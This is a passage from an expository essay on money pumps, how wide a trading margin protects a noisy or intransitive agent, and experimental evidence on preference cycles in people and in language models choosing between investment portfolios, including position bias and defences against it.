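If *s* is $10, an agent with no margin loses an average of $1.70 per offer, and a $20 margin reduces this to 3.3 cents. After each sale, the exploiter can offer the first guitar back on the same terms, so two guitars are enough for any number of trades. A thousand offers cost the agent about $1,700 without the margin and $33 with it, but a million cost it about $33,000 even with the margin.

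The exploiter could also take its profit in goods. Offering to swap the agent's guitar for one worth $5 less, at no charge, is as likely to succeed as offering an equally good one and charging $5 for the swap.

A stable cycle makes the problem worse. If every swap in the cycle has an average judged gain of *c*, the agent accepts when the error exceeds *m* + *p* − *c*, so the cycle reduces the effective margin by *c*. With *c* equal to *s*, a margin of 2*s* protects the agent only as well as a margin of *s* would against error alone, and the exploiter takes ten times as much as it would without the cycle. The agent needs a margin that exceeds *c* by enough to protect against error.

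These results depend on the shape of the normal distribution, which allows errors of any size. If the agent's judgement is never wrong by more than $40, a $40 margin stops the losses completely. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) distinguishes errors in judgement from errors in the response, such as giving an unintended answer. No margin prevents the second kind. If an agent presses the wrong button once in every thousand offers, whatever the price, an exploiter that charges $500 will make an average of 50 cents an offer. A price limit, or a second button to confirm the trade, would protect this agent better than a wider margin.

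### More offers need a wider margin

An agent might want to make it unlikely that it accepts even one worthless swap. Over *N* offers of swaps with no true gain, at prices of zero or more, the expected number of acceptances is at most

*N* × [1 − Φ(*m*/*s*)].

For any *z* of zero or more, 1 − Φ(*z*) is at most ½*e*^(−*z*²/2). If the agent sets its margin at

*m* = *s* × √(2 ln *N*),

then *e*^(−*m*²/2*s*²) equals 1/*N*, and the expected number of false acceptances is at most one half. The bound is cautious. A thousand offers call for a margin of about 3.7*s*, which gives an expected 0.1 false acceptances, and a million call for about 5.3*s*, which gives 0.07.

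The margin therefore grows slowly. With an error of $10, it rises from $37 to $53 as the number of offers rises a thousandfold. If the agent kept the $37 margin for a million offers, it could expect to accept about 100 worthless swaps.

An agent that does not know how many offers it will get can raise its margin with each offer. If it uses a margin of *s* × √(4 ln *k*) for the *k*th offer, the chance of a false acceptance on that offer is at most 1/(2*k*²). These chances add up to less than 0.83, so the agent can expect less than one false acceptance however many offers it gets. But it eventually demands such large gains that it turns down almost everything.

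### Thresholds with random choice

Luce proposed two theories of imperfect judgement, and neither covers both small and large differences in utility well. His 1956 theory of semiorders does not specify what an agent chooses when two options are too close to distinguish. Under his 1959 random-choice rule, an agent chooses each option with probability proportional to its utility, so it chooses an option with utility 1 over one with utility 99 once in a hundred times, however obvious the difference.

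*Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) combines a threshold with random choice. The agent gives each option a range of utilities and a single utility within that range. It first eliminates every option whose range lies entirely below another's, then chooses among the rest with probability proportional to their single utilities.

| Option | Utility | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 to 15 |
| B | 10 | 10 to 13 |
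| C | 8 | 8 to 11 |

The agent never chooses C over A, because their ranges do not overlap. It chooses A over B with probability 12/22, or 55 per cent, and B over C with probability 10/18, or 56 per cent. If all three are on offer, it eliminates C and chooses between A and B with the same probabilities as before.

Horan proves that an agent's choices fit a rule of this kind exactly when they satisfy two conditions from Luce's 1959 book. Under the first, if every option has some chance against every other, the odds between two options must not depend on what else is available. If an option never wins against some other option on the menu, removing it must not change the remaining probabilities. The second condition is a form of transitivity, under which an agent that chooses *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* at least half the time must always choose *x* over *z* if one of those two choices is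 certain.

Together these conditions imply weak stochastic transitivity, but they do not prevent a money pump. An agent that chooses afresh at each offer will accept a free swap of A for B 45 per cent of the time and of B for C 44 per cent of the time. Once it holds C, it will always choose A over C. If a price simply lowers an option's range, the agent will pay a little to swap C for A.

A trading margin closes this gap completely. If the agent swaps only when the new item's range, after the price, lies entirely above the old one's, it never makes a losing trade, however many offers it receives, because a higher range always goes with a higher utility. Unlike the agent in Thurstone's model, Horan's agent never confuses options that are far enough apart.

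### Are human cycles only noise?

Whether people have stable cycles is harder to establish than Tversky's experiment suggested. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student who regularly lets his adviser choose between two meeting places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, but she is choosing whichever place is closer to where she is teaching that day. Her ranking is consistent on each of her three teaching days, and the cycle appears only when the days are combined.

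The three psychologists therefore tested a different model, in which a person may have a different ranking at each choice but never has a cycle. This model requires every three options to satisfy the triangle inequality

*P*(*x*, *y*) + *P*(*y*, *z*) − *P*(*x*, *z*) ≤ 1.

The adviser satisfies it, since ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Another adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 per cent of the time. He violates the condition, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, but his choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so neither condition implies the other. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026) applies both conditions to language models.

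Regenwetter and colleagues found little evidence against a model in which rankings vary but each one is consistent. They reanalysed 107 data sets in which many people had each made the same choices, and only four violated the model significantly at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance would produce. Only one of Tversky's eight students violated it significantly. Iverson and Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant.

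They also ran a new experiment with 18 undergraduates, whom they did not screen for signs of intransitivity. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set used Tversky's prizes, updated to 2007 dollars, another had gambles with equal expected values, and the third offered prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two violated the model significantly, both from the same student. In simulations, the test detected 76.6 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen patterns that broke the model.

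The shifting-rankings model can fit choices that look like a stable cycle, though. Tversky's first student followed the cycle in 82 of 100 choices between the five pairs that formed it. Any ranking of five gambles must disagree with at least one step of the cycle, so a person with shifting rankings can follow it in at most 80 choices on average. The student exceeded this limit by only two choices, and the full test gave a *p*-value of 0.34. But to get so close to 80, a person would have to switch among the five rankings that each break the cycle at a different step, using each about a fifth of the time. That is possible, but a rule that compares prizes when the odds look similar is a simpler explanation.

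Treating all the variation as error can require high error rates. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) notes that Sopher and Gigliotti could explain apparent cycles by random mistakes only if people made them more than a quarter of the time on some choices. Such rates are not absurd for close choices, but the explanation then relies heavily on error. Rare cycles don't prove that rankings are stable either, because some random ways of choosing also produce few cycles (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012).

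#### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for cycles in a more promising place. They used a paradox from 1959 to design sets of three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. The set that produced the most cycles was:

| Lottery | Prizes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
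| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

If someone plays all three, X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. A person who always chose the one more likely to pay more would therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which is a cycle.

A hundred students at the University of Warwick chose between the lotteries in each pair, ranked all three, and later did both tasks again. Their choices formed a cycle 59 per cent of the time for this set and 26.5 per cent on average across ten sets. A person who draws a new consistent ranking for each choice can produce cycles at most 8/27 (about 30 per cent) of the time. Most cycles ran in the opposite direction to the paradox, with students choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z.

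In 366 cases, a student made the same three choices both times, and 117 of these were cycles. If the cycles came from new errors each time, the same one should rarely appear twice. The 51 most consistent students averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the other students.

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objected that both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality can give the wrong answer when people differ in their preferences or some choices cause more errors than others. He used the repeated choices to estimate the error rates and the true preferences together. He found convincing evidence of stable cycles in three of the ten sets, with an estimated 51, 34 and 38 per cent of students having them. His estimate for an eleventh set, the control, was zero. Across all 11 sets, the average for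 the more common cycle was 18 per cent. The 51 per cent estimate, for the set in the table, is the least secure, because 33 students abandoned that cycle the second time and only 13 adopted it. The model fitted the other two sets well. In a reply, Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, took the reanalysis as general support for the original evidence.

#### Using response times

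*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses the slowness of close choices to separate preferences from errors. Suppose a person chooses *x* more often than *y* within every time limit. If response times get shorter as preference gets stronger, and the errors average zero, the person must prefer *x* to *y*. The proof does not require the errors to have any particular distribution, and it also covers people whose rankings shift.

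They applied the test to two earlier experiments. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices between lotteries, and in the other, 30 people each made 200 choices in a brain scanner. One person in the scanner chose lottery A over B 65 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time and C over A 60 per cent of the time, and the response times confirmed all three preferences. Another person showed a similar cycle, with rates of 55, 80 and 60 per cent, but the response times did not confirm the last preference, so that cycle could be noise. Of the chains of lotteries for which the test could establish every preference, an average of 19 per cent were cycles in the larger experiment and 14 per cent in the scanner experiment.

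Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence of cyclic preferences. However, their theorem treats the choice frequencies and response times as exactly known, and the scanner experiment had only 20 choices per pair. Someone with no preference between two lotteries would have about a 25% chance of choosing a given one at least 12 times out of 20. Some of the cycles could therefore be due to chance, although chance would have to affect the response times as well.

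Noisy choices do not always come with stable cycles. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) found that people with damage to this part of the brain, which is involved in valuing options, chose less consistently, but that a model with transitive preferences fitted all of them. Stable cycles seem uncommon among ordinary gambles and much more common in a few sets that researchers designed to produce them. An exploiter can also choose the set, so the rarity of cycles among ordinary gambles gives an agent little protection.

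### Averaging, memory and fewer offers

An agent can reduce random error by judging each swap several times and averaging the results. If the errors are independent, the average of *k* judgements has a standard deviation of *s*/√*k*. With 16 judgements, a standard deviation of $10 falls to $2.50, and the margin needed for a thousand offers falls from $37 to about $9.30. The agent should decide in advance how many judgements to make, because stopping as soon as the average looks favourable gives the exploiter extra chances to benefit from an error.

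Averaging does not remove an error that recurs every time, so an agent with a stable cycle will only become more certain of each step. Averaging also fails if the exploiter controls how the options appear. When Butler and Pogrebna offered only Y (a certain £10) and Z from the table, students chose Z in 129 of 200 choices. In 97 of those 129 cases, the same student ranked Y above Z when X was also on the screen. An exploiter could charge such a student to swap Y for Z, then display X as well and charge for the swap back. Asking the student about Y and Z many times, without X, would only confirm the preference for Z. The student would do better to choose what to compare the lotteries with, for example by always judging them against the same fixed list.

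Another remedy is to store past judgements and reuse them. The agent should store a value for each item rather than its answer to each comparison, because stored answers can form a cycle, which reuse would make permanent. An agent that has stored a value of $310 for a guitar worth $300 may overpay by $10, but an exploiter cannot repeat that gain unless it gets the agent to value the guitar again.

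People may find this hard to do from memory. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) cites a study by Duersch and colleagues in which 85 per cent of participants had the same attitude to risk two months later, but only 57 per cent had the same attitude to gambles with unknown odds. Duersch and colleagues attributed the instability to people being unable to recall their earlier decisions. A written list would avoid this problem, but the agent would still have to update it when an item's value really changed.

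The agent can also limit the number of offers it considers, or charge for considering them. With an error of $10 and a margin of $20, a fee of 4 cents an offer exceeds the 3.3 cents an exploiter can expect to make from swapping equally good guitars. Without the margin, the fee would have to be more than $1.70, which would also discourage many honest traders.

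## How wide a margin would the choices of people and language models require?

Lanier and colleagues used shopping records to infer what people want from what they buy, a method economists call revealed preference. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, the economist infers that they like the first at least as much as the second. If the second was cheaper, the economist infers that they like the first more, because they could have bought the second and spent the money left over on something else they wanted.

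### Two shopping trips

The example below scales up one from *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2022). A shopper spends $10 on each of two trips.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | $0.50 | $1.00 | 4 apples, 8 pears | $10 | $5 |
| Second trip | $1.00 | $0.50 | 10 apples | $10 | $8 |

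On the first trip the shopper bought the mixed basket when they could have had the 10 apples for $5, so they prefer the basket. On the second trip they bought the apples when they could have had the mixed basket for $8, so they prefer the apples. No utility function in which more is better fits both purchases.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such patterns. It applies to any chain of purchases in which the shopper, when buying each basket, could have afforded the next one. GARP requires that, when the shopper bought the last basket, the first was not cheaper than the last. Sydney Afriat and later economists proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function of this kind explains all of them.

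The Afriat efficiency index measures how far a shopper is from satisfying GARP by ignoring small savings. For a fraction *e*, one basket counts as preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most *e* times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest *e* can go before a forbidden cycle appears. In the example, both comparisons count when *e* is 0.9, because $5 and $8 are both less than $9. Just below 0.8, the $8 basket is too expensive to count and the cycle disappears, so the index is 0.8.

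### Thresholds that explain the choices

A shopper who cannot tell similar baskets apart might also buy in this way. Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, calculated how coarse the shopper's judgement would have to be. In this model the shopper's preferences form an interval order, so the threshold can vary from basket to basket. The shopper always prefers a basket enlarged by a factor of *λ* or more to the original, where *λ* is the just-noticeable difference. Dziewulski proved that the smallest *λ* that explains the purchases is the inverse of the Afriat index. The index here is 0.8, so the smallest *λ* is 1/0.8 = 1.25.

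To see why, suppose *λ* is 1.2. On the second trip, a mixed basket 1.2 times as large would have cost $9.60. The shopper could afford it but bought the apples, so the larger basket was not noticeably better than the apples. But it was noticeably better than the ordinary mixed basket, so the apples must have a higher underlying utility than the ordinary mixed basket. On the first trip, 12 apples would have cost $6, and the same reasoning implies that the mixed basket has a higher utility than the apples, which is a contradiction. If *λ* is 1.3, the larger mixed basket costs $10.40, which the shopper could not afford, and the contradiction disappears. An interval order can therefore explain a cycle whenever the cycle's weakest step is below the threshold.

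A semiorder is stricter because the threshold is the same everywhere. Dziewulski proved in an earlier paper that a large step then counts as several thresholds. With *λ* at 1.3, the shopper could have enlarged the 10 apples twice on the first trip, for $8.45. The doubly enlarged basket is more than two thresholds above the 10 apples, and the mixed basket is at most one threshold below the doubly enlarged basket. The mixed basket is therefore noticeably better than the 10 apples, so the shopper should have bought it on the second trip. The conflict lasts until *λ* exceeds the square root of 2, about 1.41, when the doubly enlarged basket costs more than $10.

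The general test counts how many times the shopper could have enlarged each rejected basket by a factor of *λ* and still afforded it. A semiorder explains the purchases if the average count is below 1 in every cycle. This is close to a condition on the geometric mean of the price ratios around the cycle, but not identical, because the counts are whole numbers. Here the ratios are $10/$5 = 2 and $10/$8 = 1.25, with a geometric mean of 1.58. Dziewulski shows that the just-noticeable difference is between the square root of the worst cycle's geometric mean and the geometric mean itself, here between 1.26 and 1.58.

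### From a threshold to a margin

The purchases imply that the buyer sees a gain of at least $5 in swapping the apples for the mixed basket and at least $2 in swapping back. If the gains are exactly $5 and $2, a $2 margin stops an exploiter that can only charge for swaps. That margin is 20 per cent of the budget, which equals one minus the Afriat index. An exploiter that can also subsidise swaps can profit until the margin reaches $3.50, the mean gain over the cycle.

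In 2011, Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed a measure that gives the second figure directly. Their money pump index is the profit from a cycle divided by the shopper's total spending in that cycle. Here the profit is $5 + $2 = $7 on spending of $20, so the index is 35 per cent. A margin set as a percentage of the agent's spending has to be at least this large to stop the pump.

| Measure | Value in the example | Margin it suggests |
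|---|---|---|
| Afriat index | 0.80 | $2.00 |
| Just-noticeable difference, interval order | 1.25 | $2.00 |
| Just-noticeable difference, semiorder | 1.41 | $2.93 |
| Money pump index | 35% | $3.50 |
| Allen and Rehbeck's additive error | $3.50 | $3.50 |

A shopper who used the semiorder threshold as a margin would therefore still lose up to $1.14 a lap to a subsidising exploiter, even though the threshold is wide enough to explain the shopper's choices.

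The last row is in dollars because Allen and Rehbeck's measure adds an error to utility instead of shrinking budgets. Allen and Rehbeck later showed, as Echenique notes, that the choice of units matters. Suppose one shopper's worst mistake is $2 on a $20 basket and another's is $10 on a $500 basket. The first shopper looks less consistent in percentages (10% against 2%) but more consistent in dollars. An agent with a flat margin needs the dollar figure, and one whose margin grows with the value of the goods needs the percentage.

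### Dutch savers and supermarket shoppers

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested 1,182 Dutch adults online. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account, chosen at random, would pay out. The prices of the accounts changed each time. Of the 1,182 people, 951 violated GARP, and the mean Afriat index was 0.881. On average, then, a margin of about 12 per cent of the budget would have broken every observed cycle at its weakest step.

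Dziewulski converted these results into just-noticeable differences. The median was 1.075, which corresponds to a margin of 7 per cent of the budget. The mean was higher, at 1.18, because a minority of people were very inconsistent. The 90th percentile was 1.48, so one person in ten would have needed a margin of about 32 per cent or more.

These figures assume that each person's threshold stays the same across all 25 decisions. If the threshold can change from one decision to the next, the median person needs an average of only 1.005, or half a per cent, and the mean across people is 1.021. Most decisions required almost no threshold and a few required a large one. These lower averages don't help an agent that has to choose its margin in advance, because it doesn't know which decisions will require a large threshold.

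Some groups needed wider thresholds than others. With other characteristics held constant, people over 65 had a just-noticeable difference about 0.16 higher than people under 35. Households earning at least €5,000 a month had one about 0.10 lower than those earning less than €2,500. Dziewulski also compares the thresholds with those for physical sensations, which range from 1.7 per cent for cold to 25 per cent for bitterness. The median saver's threshold falls within this range, but Dziewulski is cautious about the comparison because choosing between investments may have little in common with tasting something.

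Dziewulski's earlier paper used 26 months of supermarket records from each of 494 American households. Of these households, 396 violated GARP. Their median just-noticeable difference under a semiorder was 1.07, and 65 per cent had one of 1.10 or less. Dziewulski also calculated each household's Afriat index and the money pump index of its worst cycle. The table converts these into margins, as percentages of monthly grocery spending.

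| Households that violated GARP | Margin against an exploiter that only charges | Margin against one that also subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| More consistent quarter, at most | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Median | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Less consistent quarter, at least | 7.4% | 12.7% |
| Least consistent household | 31.3% | 40.1% |

The margins in the last column are minimums. A household that paid $10 when another basket cost $8 might have been willing to pay $12, and a subsidising exploiter can also use closed chains that do not violate GARP.

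A household's worst month may not be typical. Dziewulski considered shoppers whose threshold varies at random from month to month, with an average of 2 per cent. Over 26 months, such a shopper's threshold has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 8 per cent at least once. An average of 2 per cent was enough to account for 61 per cent of the households that violated GARP. Accounting for all of them required an average above 10 per cent.

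#### The same people in two settings

The margin a person needs for groceries may not predict the one they need for investments. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China chose in both settings. They used two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases and asked each customer to make 22 investment decisions like those in the Dutch study. The mean Afriat index was 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment. But a customer who was consistent in one setting was no more likely than anyone else to be consistent in the other.

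The correlations were higher within the experimental setting. In a second experiment with 302 customers, consistency in investment decisions correlated at 0.41 with consistency in sharing money with a stranger, and at 0.31 with consistency in choosing between ham and tomatoes. Within the supermarket, correlations between different kinds of food and between different years were all below 0.2.

The choice of measure made much less difference. Chen and colleagues calculated four measures of consistency, which had an average correlation of 0.81 with each other. The Afriat index and the money pump index were especially closely correlated, at 0.94 in the experiment and 0.89 in the supermarket. These two indices rank people in nearly the same order, although the margins they imply can differ by a factor of two.

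#### Daily purchases

Much larger inconsistencies appear in daily data. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) studied 1,664 Danish households that scanned the barcodes of everything they bought in 2015. The mean Afriat index was 0.51, so a typical household would have needed a margin of about half its daily spending, even against an exploiter that can only charge. Earlier studies of monthly supermarket data found averages of 0.97 and 0.99.

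Crawford and Pless attribute most of the gap to the number of observations. They had about 129 shopping days per household, while the earlier studies had 24 or 26 months. Extra observations can only lower the index, because they can add cycles but never remove one. They also argue that monthly totals hide real mistakes by averaging them out.

However, about 98 per cent of the prices were missing, because a scanner records a price only when the household buys the product. Crawford and Pless filled each gap with a price drawn at random from those observed for the same product, and averaged the index over 1,000 such draws. If a household skipped coffee because it was expensive that day, the randomly drawn price may be low, which would make the decision look like a mistake. A household's needs also change from day to day. Someone who buys paper towels for $5 when soap costs $4, and soap for $5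 a day later when towels cost $4, violates GARP, even if they bought each product because they had run out of it.

Crawford and Pless reply that an artefact of the data would not be related to people's emotions. Households that reported stress, anxiety or money worries chose more consistently than others in similar circumstances. This is evidence that the index reflects real differences between households. But it doesn't show that the average household needs a 49 per cent margin, because errors in the prices could lower everyone's index.

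### Problems with the Afriat index

Echenique argues that researchers often misread the index by describing a shopper with an index of 0.8 as wasting 20 per cent of their income. In the example with apples and pears, buying both baskets at the second trip's prices would have cost $18 instead of $20, a saving of 10 per cent. Buying each basket on the other trip would have cost $13, a saving of 35 per cent. Neither saving is 20 per cent, and it is not clear why either one should count as the waste. Echenique prefers a more careful reading, which is that under some utility function, the shopper could never have saved more than 20 per cent on a purchase and still done as well. This reading suits a trading margin, because both concern the size of individual mistakes.

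Another criticism is that the index depends only on the step of a cycle that saves the least. Suppose a shopper makes three $10 purchases that form a cycle, and at the time of each purchase the next basket in the cycle would have cost $10, $10 and $1 respectively. Two of the steps save nothing, so the index is 1, the same as for a fully consistent shopper. Yet an exploiter that can subsidise those two steps could take almost $9 each time round the cycle, and stopping it would require a margin of $3 on each trade. The index is safe for setting a margin only if the exploiter cannot pay the agent to trade.

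The index also ignores how often a person is inconsistent. Echenique describes two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Bob switches every period, while Alice uses the second set only one period in ten. Both have an index of 0.8, although Alice seems far more consistent. This is a serious fault in a measure meant to rank people by rationality, but it matters less for setting a margin. The exploiter can wait for Alice's rare period, so she needs as wide a margin as Bob, even though she would lose money more slowly without it.

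### Past choices and future offers

A margin wide enough to cover the inconsistencies in a person's past purchases may be far too narrow to protect them from an exploiter's offers. Dziewulski's theorem gives the smallest just-noticeable difference that explains the data, so the person's real threshold could be wider. Shops also don't set their prices to expose one customer's inconsistencies, whereas an exploiter would.

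An example from Echenique shows how much the prices matter. A shopper with $1 to spend buys three goods. They spend 98 per cent of the money on good 2 the first time and on good 3 the second time.

| | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Price of good 3 | Afriat index over the two occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First occasion | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.10 | |
| Second occasion, version one | $1.00 | $0.10 | $1.00 | 0.2 |
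| Second occasion, version two | $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 1 |

In version one, the shopper buys good 2 when good 3 is cheap and good 3 when good 2 is cheap. Each basket would have cost about 21 cents on the other occasion, so the shopper needs a margin of about 79 per cent. In version two, the first basket would have cost $1.08 on the second occasion, more than the shopper had, so the purchases reveal no cycle. The shopper's tastes change just as much in both versions. Someone who saw only version two would recommend no margin, and an exploiter could then take advantage of the shopper by offering the prices from version one.

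High scores in ordinary data may therefore reflect prices that do little to test consistency. Chen and colleagues checked for this by shuffling each customer's spending shares among the months, which keeps the customer's general habits but removes any response to prices. In the investment experiment, 77 per cent of people scored higher than at least 95 per cent of their own shuffled records, compared with only 23 per cent of supermarket customers. The customers' average index of 0.946 is weak evidence that most of them were weighing up prices consistently.

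Knowing a shopper's true threshold would make it possible to rule out some future mistakes. Dziewulski shows how to find all the baskets that a shopper with a given threshold and purchase history could choose from a new budget. A choice outside this set would prove that the threshold was wider than assumed, but the shopper would learn this only after choosing, and may already have paid by then.

A better estimate would come from tailoring offers to find the agent's largest cycle mean, much as Tversky tailored his college applicants to each student. A friendly tester could do this before the agent starts trading, and the agent could then set its margin above the largest cycle mean found. That margin might still be too small for offers that the tester didn't try.

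### Language models

People increasingly let language models make financial decisions for them, so a model's inconsistencies can cost its user money. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several small models with public weights. Each question gave the expected return and standard deviation of two portfolios, labelled A and B. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first, so the results may not apply to newer models that do.

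A language model scores every possible next word or letter, and a higher score makes that answer more likely. For the seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the scores for A and B directly. For the other five, they asked each question many times or used probabilities the developer supplied.

They found few cycles. They took sets of three portfolios in which the model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and checked whether it also preferred the first to the third. Four models always did, and seven others did at least 95 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the least consistent, at 86 per cent. A model answering at random would score 50 per cent. The wording made some difference. Qwen 3 (8B), a small model from Alibaba, fell from 96 to 90 per cent when the prompt used more neutral language.

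These percentages count cycles but do not measure their size. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's choices are unstable only when it is close to indifferent between the options. If so, most of the cycles are probably small, and a modest margin would stop them.

#### The order of the options

Before checking for cycles, Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of order by asking every question twice, with the portfolios in opposite positions, and averaging the results. An exploiter could instead put the portfolio it wants to sell in whichever position the model favours.

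When both portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models gave more than 95 per cent of the probability to the same label on average. Buchanan and Foster see no economic consequence in this, since the model gets the same portfolio either way. But an exploiter could profit from it if the model already holds one of the portfolios. The exploiter offers the other in the favoured position for a small fee, which the model pays if it still prefers that position. The exploiter can then offer the first portfolio back in the same way. The two portfolios form a two-item cycle with equal judged gains, so the margin has to be at least as large as the value the model attaches to the position.

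The published averages allow a rough estimate of this value. Buchanan and Foster assume that the gap between the scores of A and B is

gap = *b* + *κ* × (value of A − value of B),

where *b* is the effect of position and *κ* is the amount that one unit of value adds to the score. Value is the expected return in percentage points, minus a penalty for risk, so a unit is worth roughly one percentage point of return. For two identical portfolios only *b* remains. Their index of equal treatment, *R*, is 1 if the model splits its choices evenly, and is related to *b* by

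*R* = 2 / (1 + *e*^|*b*|), so |*b*| = ln(2/*R* − 1).

For Qwen 3 (8B), *R* is 0.0144, so *b* is about 4.9. Each point of value adds 0.311 to the score, so the favoured position is worth 4.9/0.311, or about 16 points. The same method gives the effect of adding a third portfolio worse than both others, which should not affect the choice between them.

| Model | Score added by one point of value | Value of the favoured position, in points | Effect of a worse third portfolio, in points |
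|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | more than 7 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 | 11 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 12 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 16 | 2.4 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 31 | 3.6 |

The expected returns in the experiment ranged from 2 to 18 per cent, so a margin wide enough to cover the position effect would block most trades for several of these models. The estimates depend on the position effect being the same for all pairs of portfolios. Buchanan and Foster assume this in their correction, but they also write that the models show the effect only when the portfolios are identical. If the effect vanishes as soon as one portfolio is slightly worse, the cycle is tiny and a small margin is enough.

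A tester could find the minimum margin for a language model by starting with two identical portfolios and gradually lowering the return of the one in the favoured position until the model switched to the other. The difference in return at that point is the model's judged gain from the swap, and the margin must be at least that large.

A model's consistency score can be misleading here. Llama 3.1 (8B) scores best of the twelve models for treating identical portfolios equally, at 0.836, compared with 0.797 for Gemma 2. Yet the position is worth five times as much to Llama as to Gemma 2, because Llama's choices respond so weakly to returns. An exploiter profits from the amount a model will give up, which depends on both *b* and *κ*.

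#### Adding a worse option

The last column of the table matters because an exploiter can control what else is on the menu. If a worse third portfolio makes B look better relative to A, the exploiter can show it when selling B and remove it when selling A back. If A and B are otherwise equal and the third portfolio favours B by 4 points, the two swaps have judged gains of 4 points and zero, so the cycle mean is 2 points. If the exploiter finds another portfolio that favours A by the same amount, it can show that one when selling A back, which raises the cycle mean to 4 points. A margin of about 7 points would cover the average effect in all seven models, although some portfolios will have a larger effect than average.

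#### Asking in both orders

An agent that relies on a language model can defend itself against the order effect better than by using a wide margin. It can ask each question in both orders and average the scores, as Buchanan and Foster did. If it cannot see the scores, it can accept a swap only when the model chooses the new item in both positions. The new item then has to win even in the unfavoured position, so its advantage must be larger than the position bias. This rule works like a margin exactly as wide as the bias, without anyone having to measure it, but it also rejects every improvement smaller than the bias.

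Asking twice does not remove the randomness in a model's answers. Models usually pick each answer with the probability they assign to it, and even with no position effect, Llama 3.1 (8B) would choose a portfolio worth 10 points more only about 60 per cent of the time. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model always gives its highest-scoring answer, but any bias from position or from extra options still affects the scores.

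#### Training the inconsistency away

Buchanan and Foster also trained two versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a chosen utility function. The training rewarded scores that matched the function and penalised any effect of order or of worse third options. One version was almost neutral towards risk and the other was more cautious.

| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Value of the favoured position, in points | Effect of a worse third portfolio, in points | Chains of preferences without a cycle |
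|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.5 | 4.1 | 99.4% |
| Trained, almost risk-neutral | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Trained, more cautious | 0.04 | 0.6 | 95.8% |

By the same rough conversion, a margin of less than one point would cover the average effect of order and of extra options in either trained version. The tests used new portfolios but the same kind of question, so they do not show how the models would behave with other goods. The cautious version had cycles in 5 of the 120 chains tested, slightly more than before training, and a margin would also have to cover the largest of those cycles.

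## What does a margin cost in good trades missed?

A wide margin stops more cycles than a narrow one, but it also makes the agent refuse more trades that would benefit it. When offers are independent, the agent loses little as long as the margin is small compared with the gains available. But if a large improvement is available only in small steps, the agent can miss all of it.

### Independent offers

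Suppose that refusing one offer has no effect on later ones, and that the agent judges every offer correctly. With a margin of *m*, it misses the offers whose gain, after the price, is between 0 and *m*. Let *f* be the density of offers near zero, meaning the share of offers per dollar of gain. The agent then misses about *f* × *m* of all offers, with an average gain of about *m*/2 each. The expected loss per offer is therefore about

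½ × *f* × *m*².

Doubling the margin doubles the number of good trades missed and also doubles their average gain, so the loss is four times as large.

For example, suppose the results of offers are spread evenly between a $10 loss and a $10 gain, so *f* is 1/20. Half the offers are good, with an average gain of $5. An agent with no margin therefore gains an average of $2.50 per offer.

| Margin | Good trades missed | Loss per offer | Share of the available gain lost |
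|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 5% | 0.6 cents | 0.25% |
| $1 | 10% | 2.5 cents | 1% |
| $2 | 20% | 10 cents | 4% |
| $5 | 50% | 62.5 cents | 25% |
| $10 | 100% | $2.50 | 100% |
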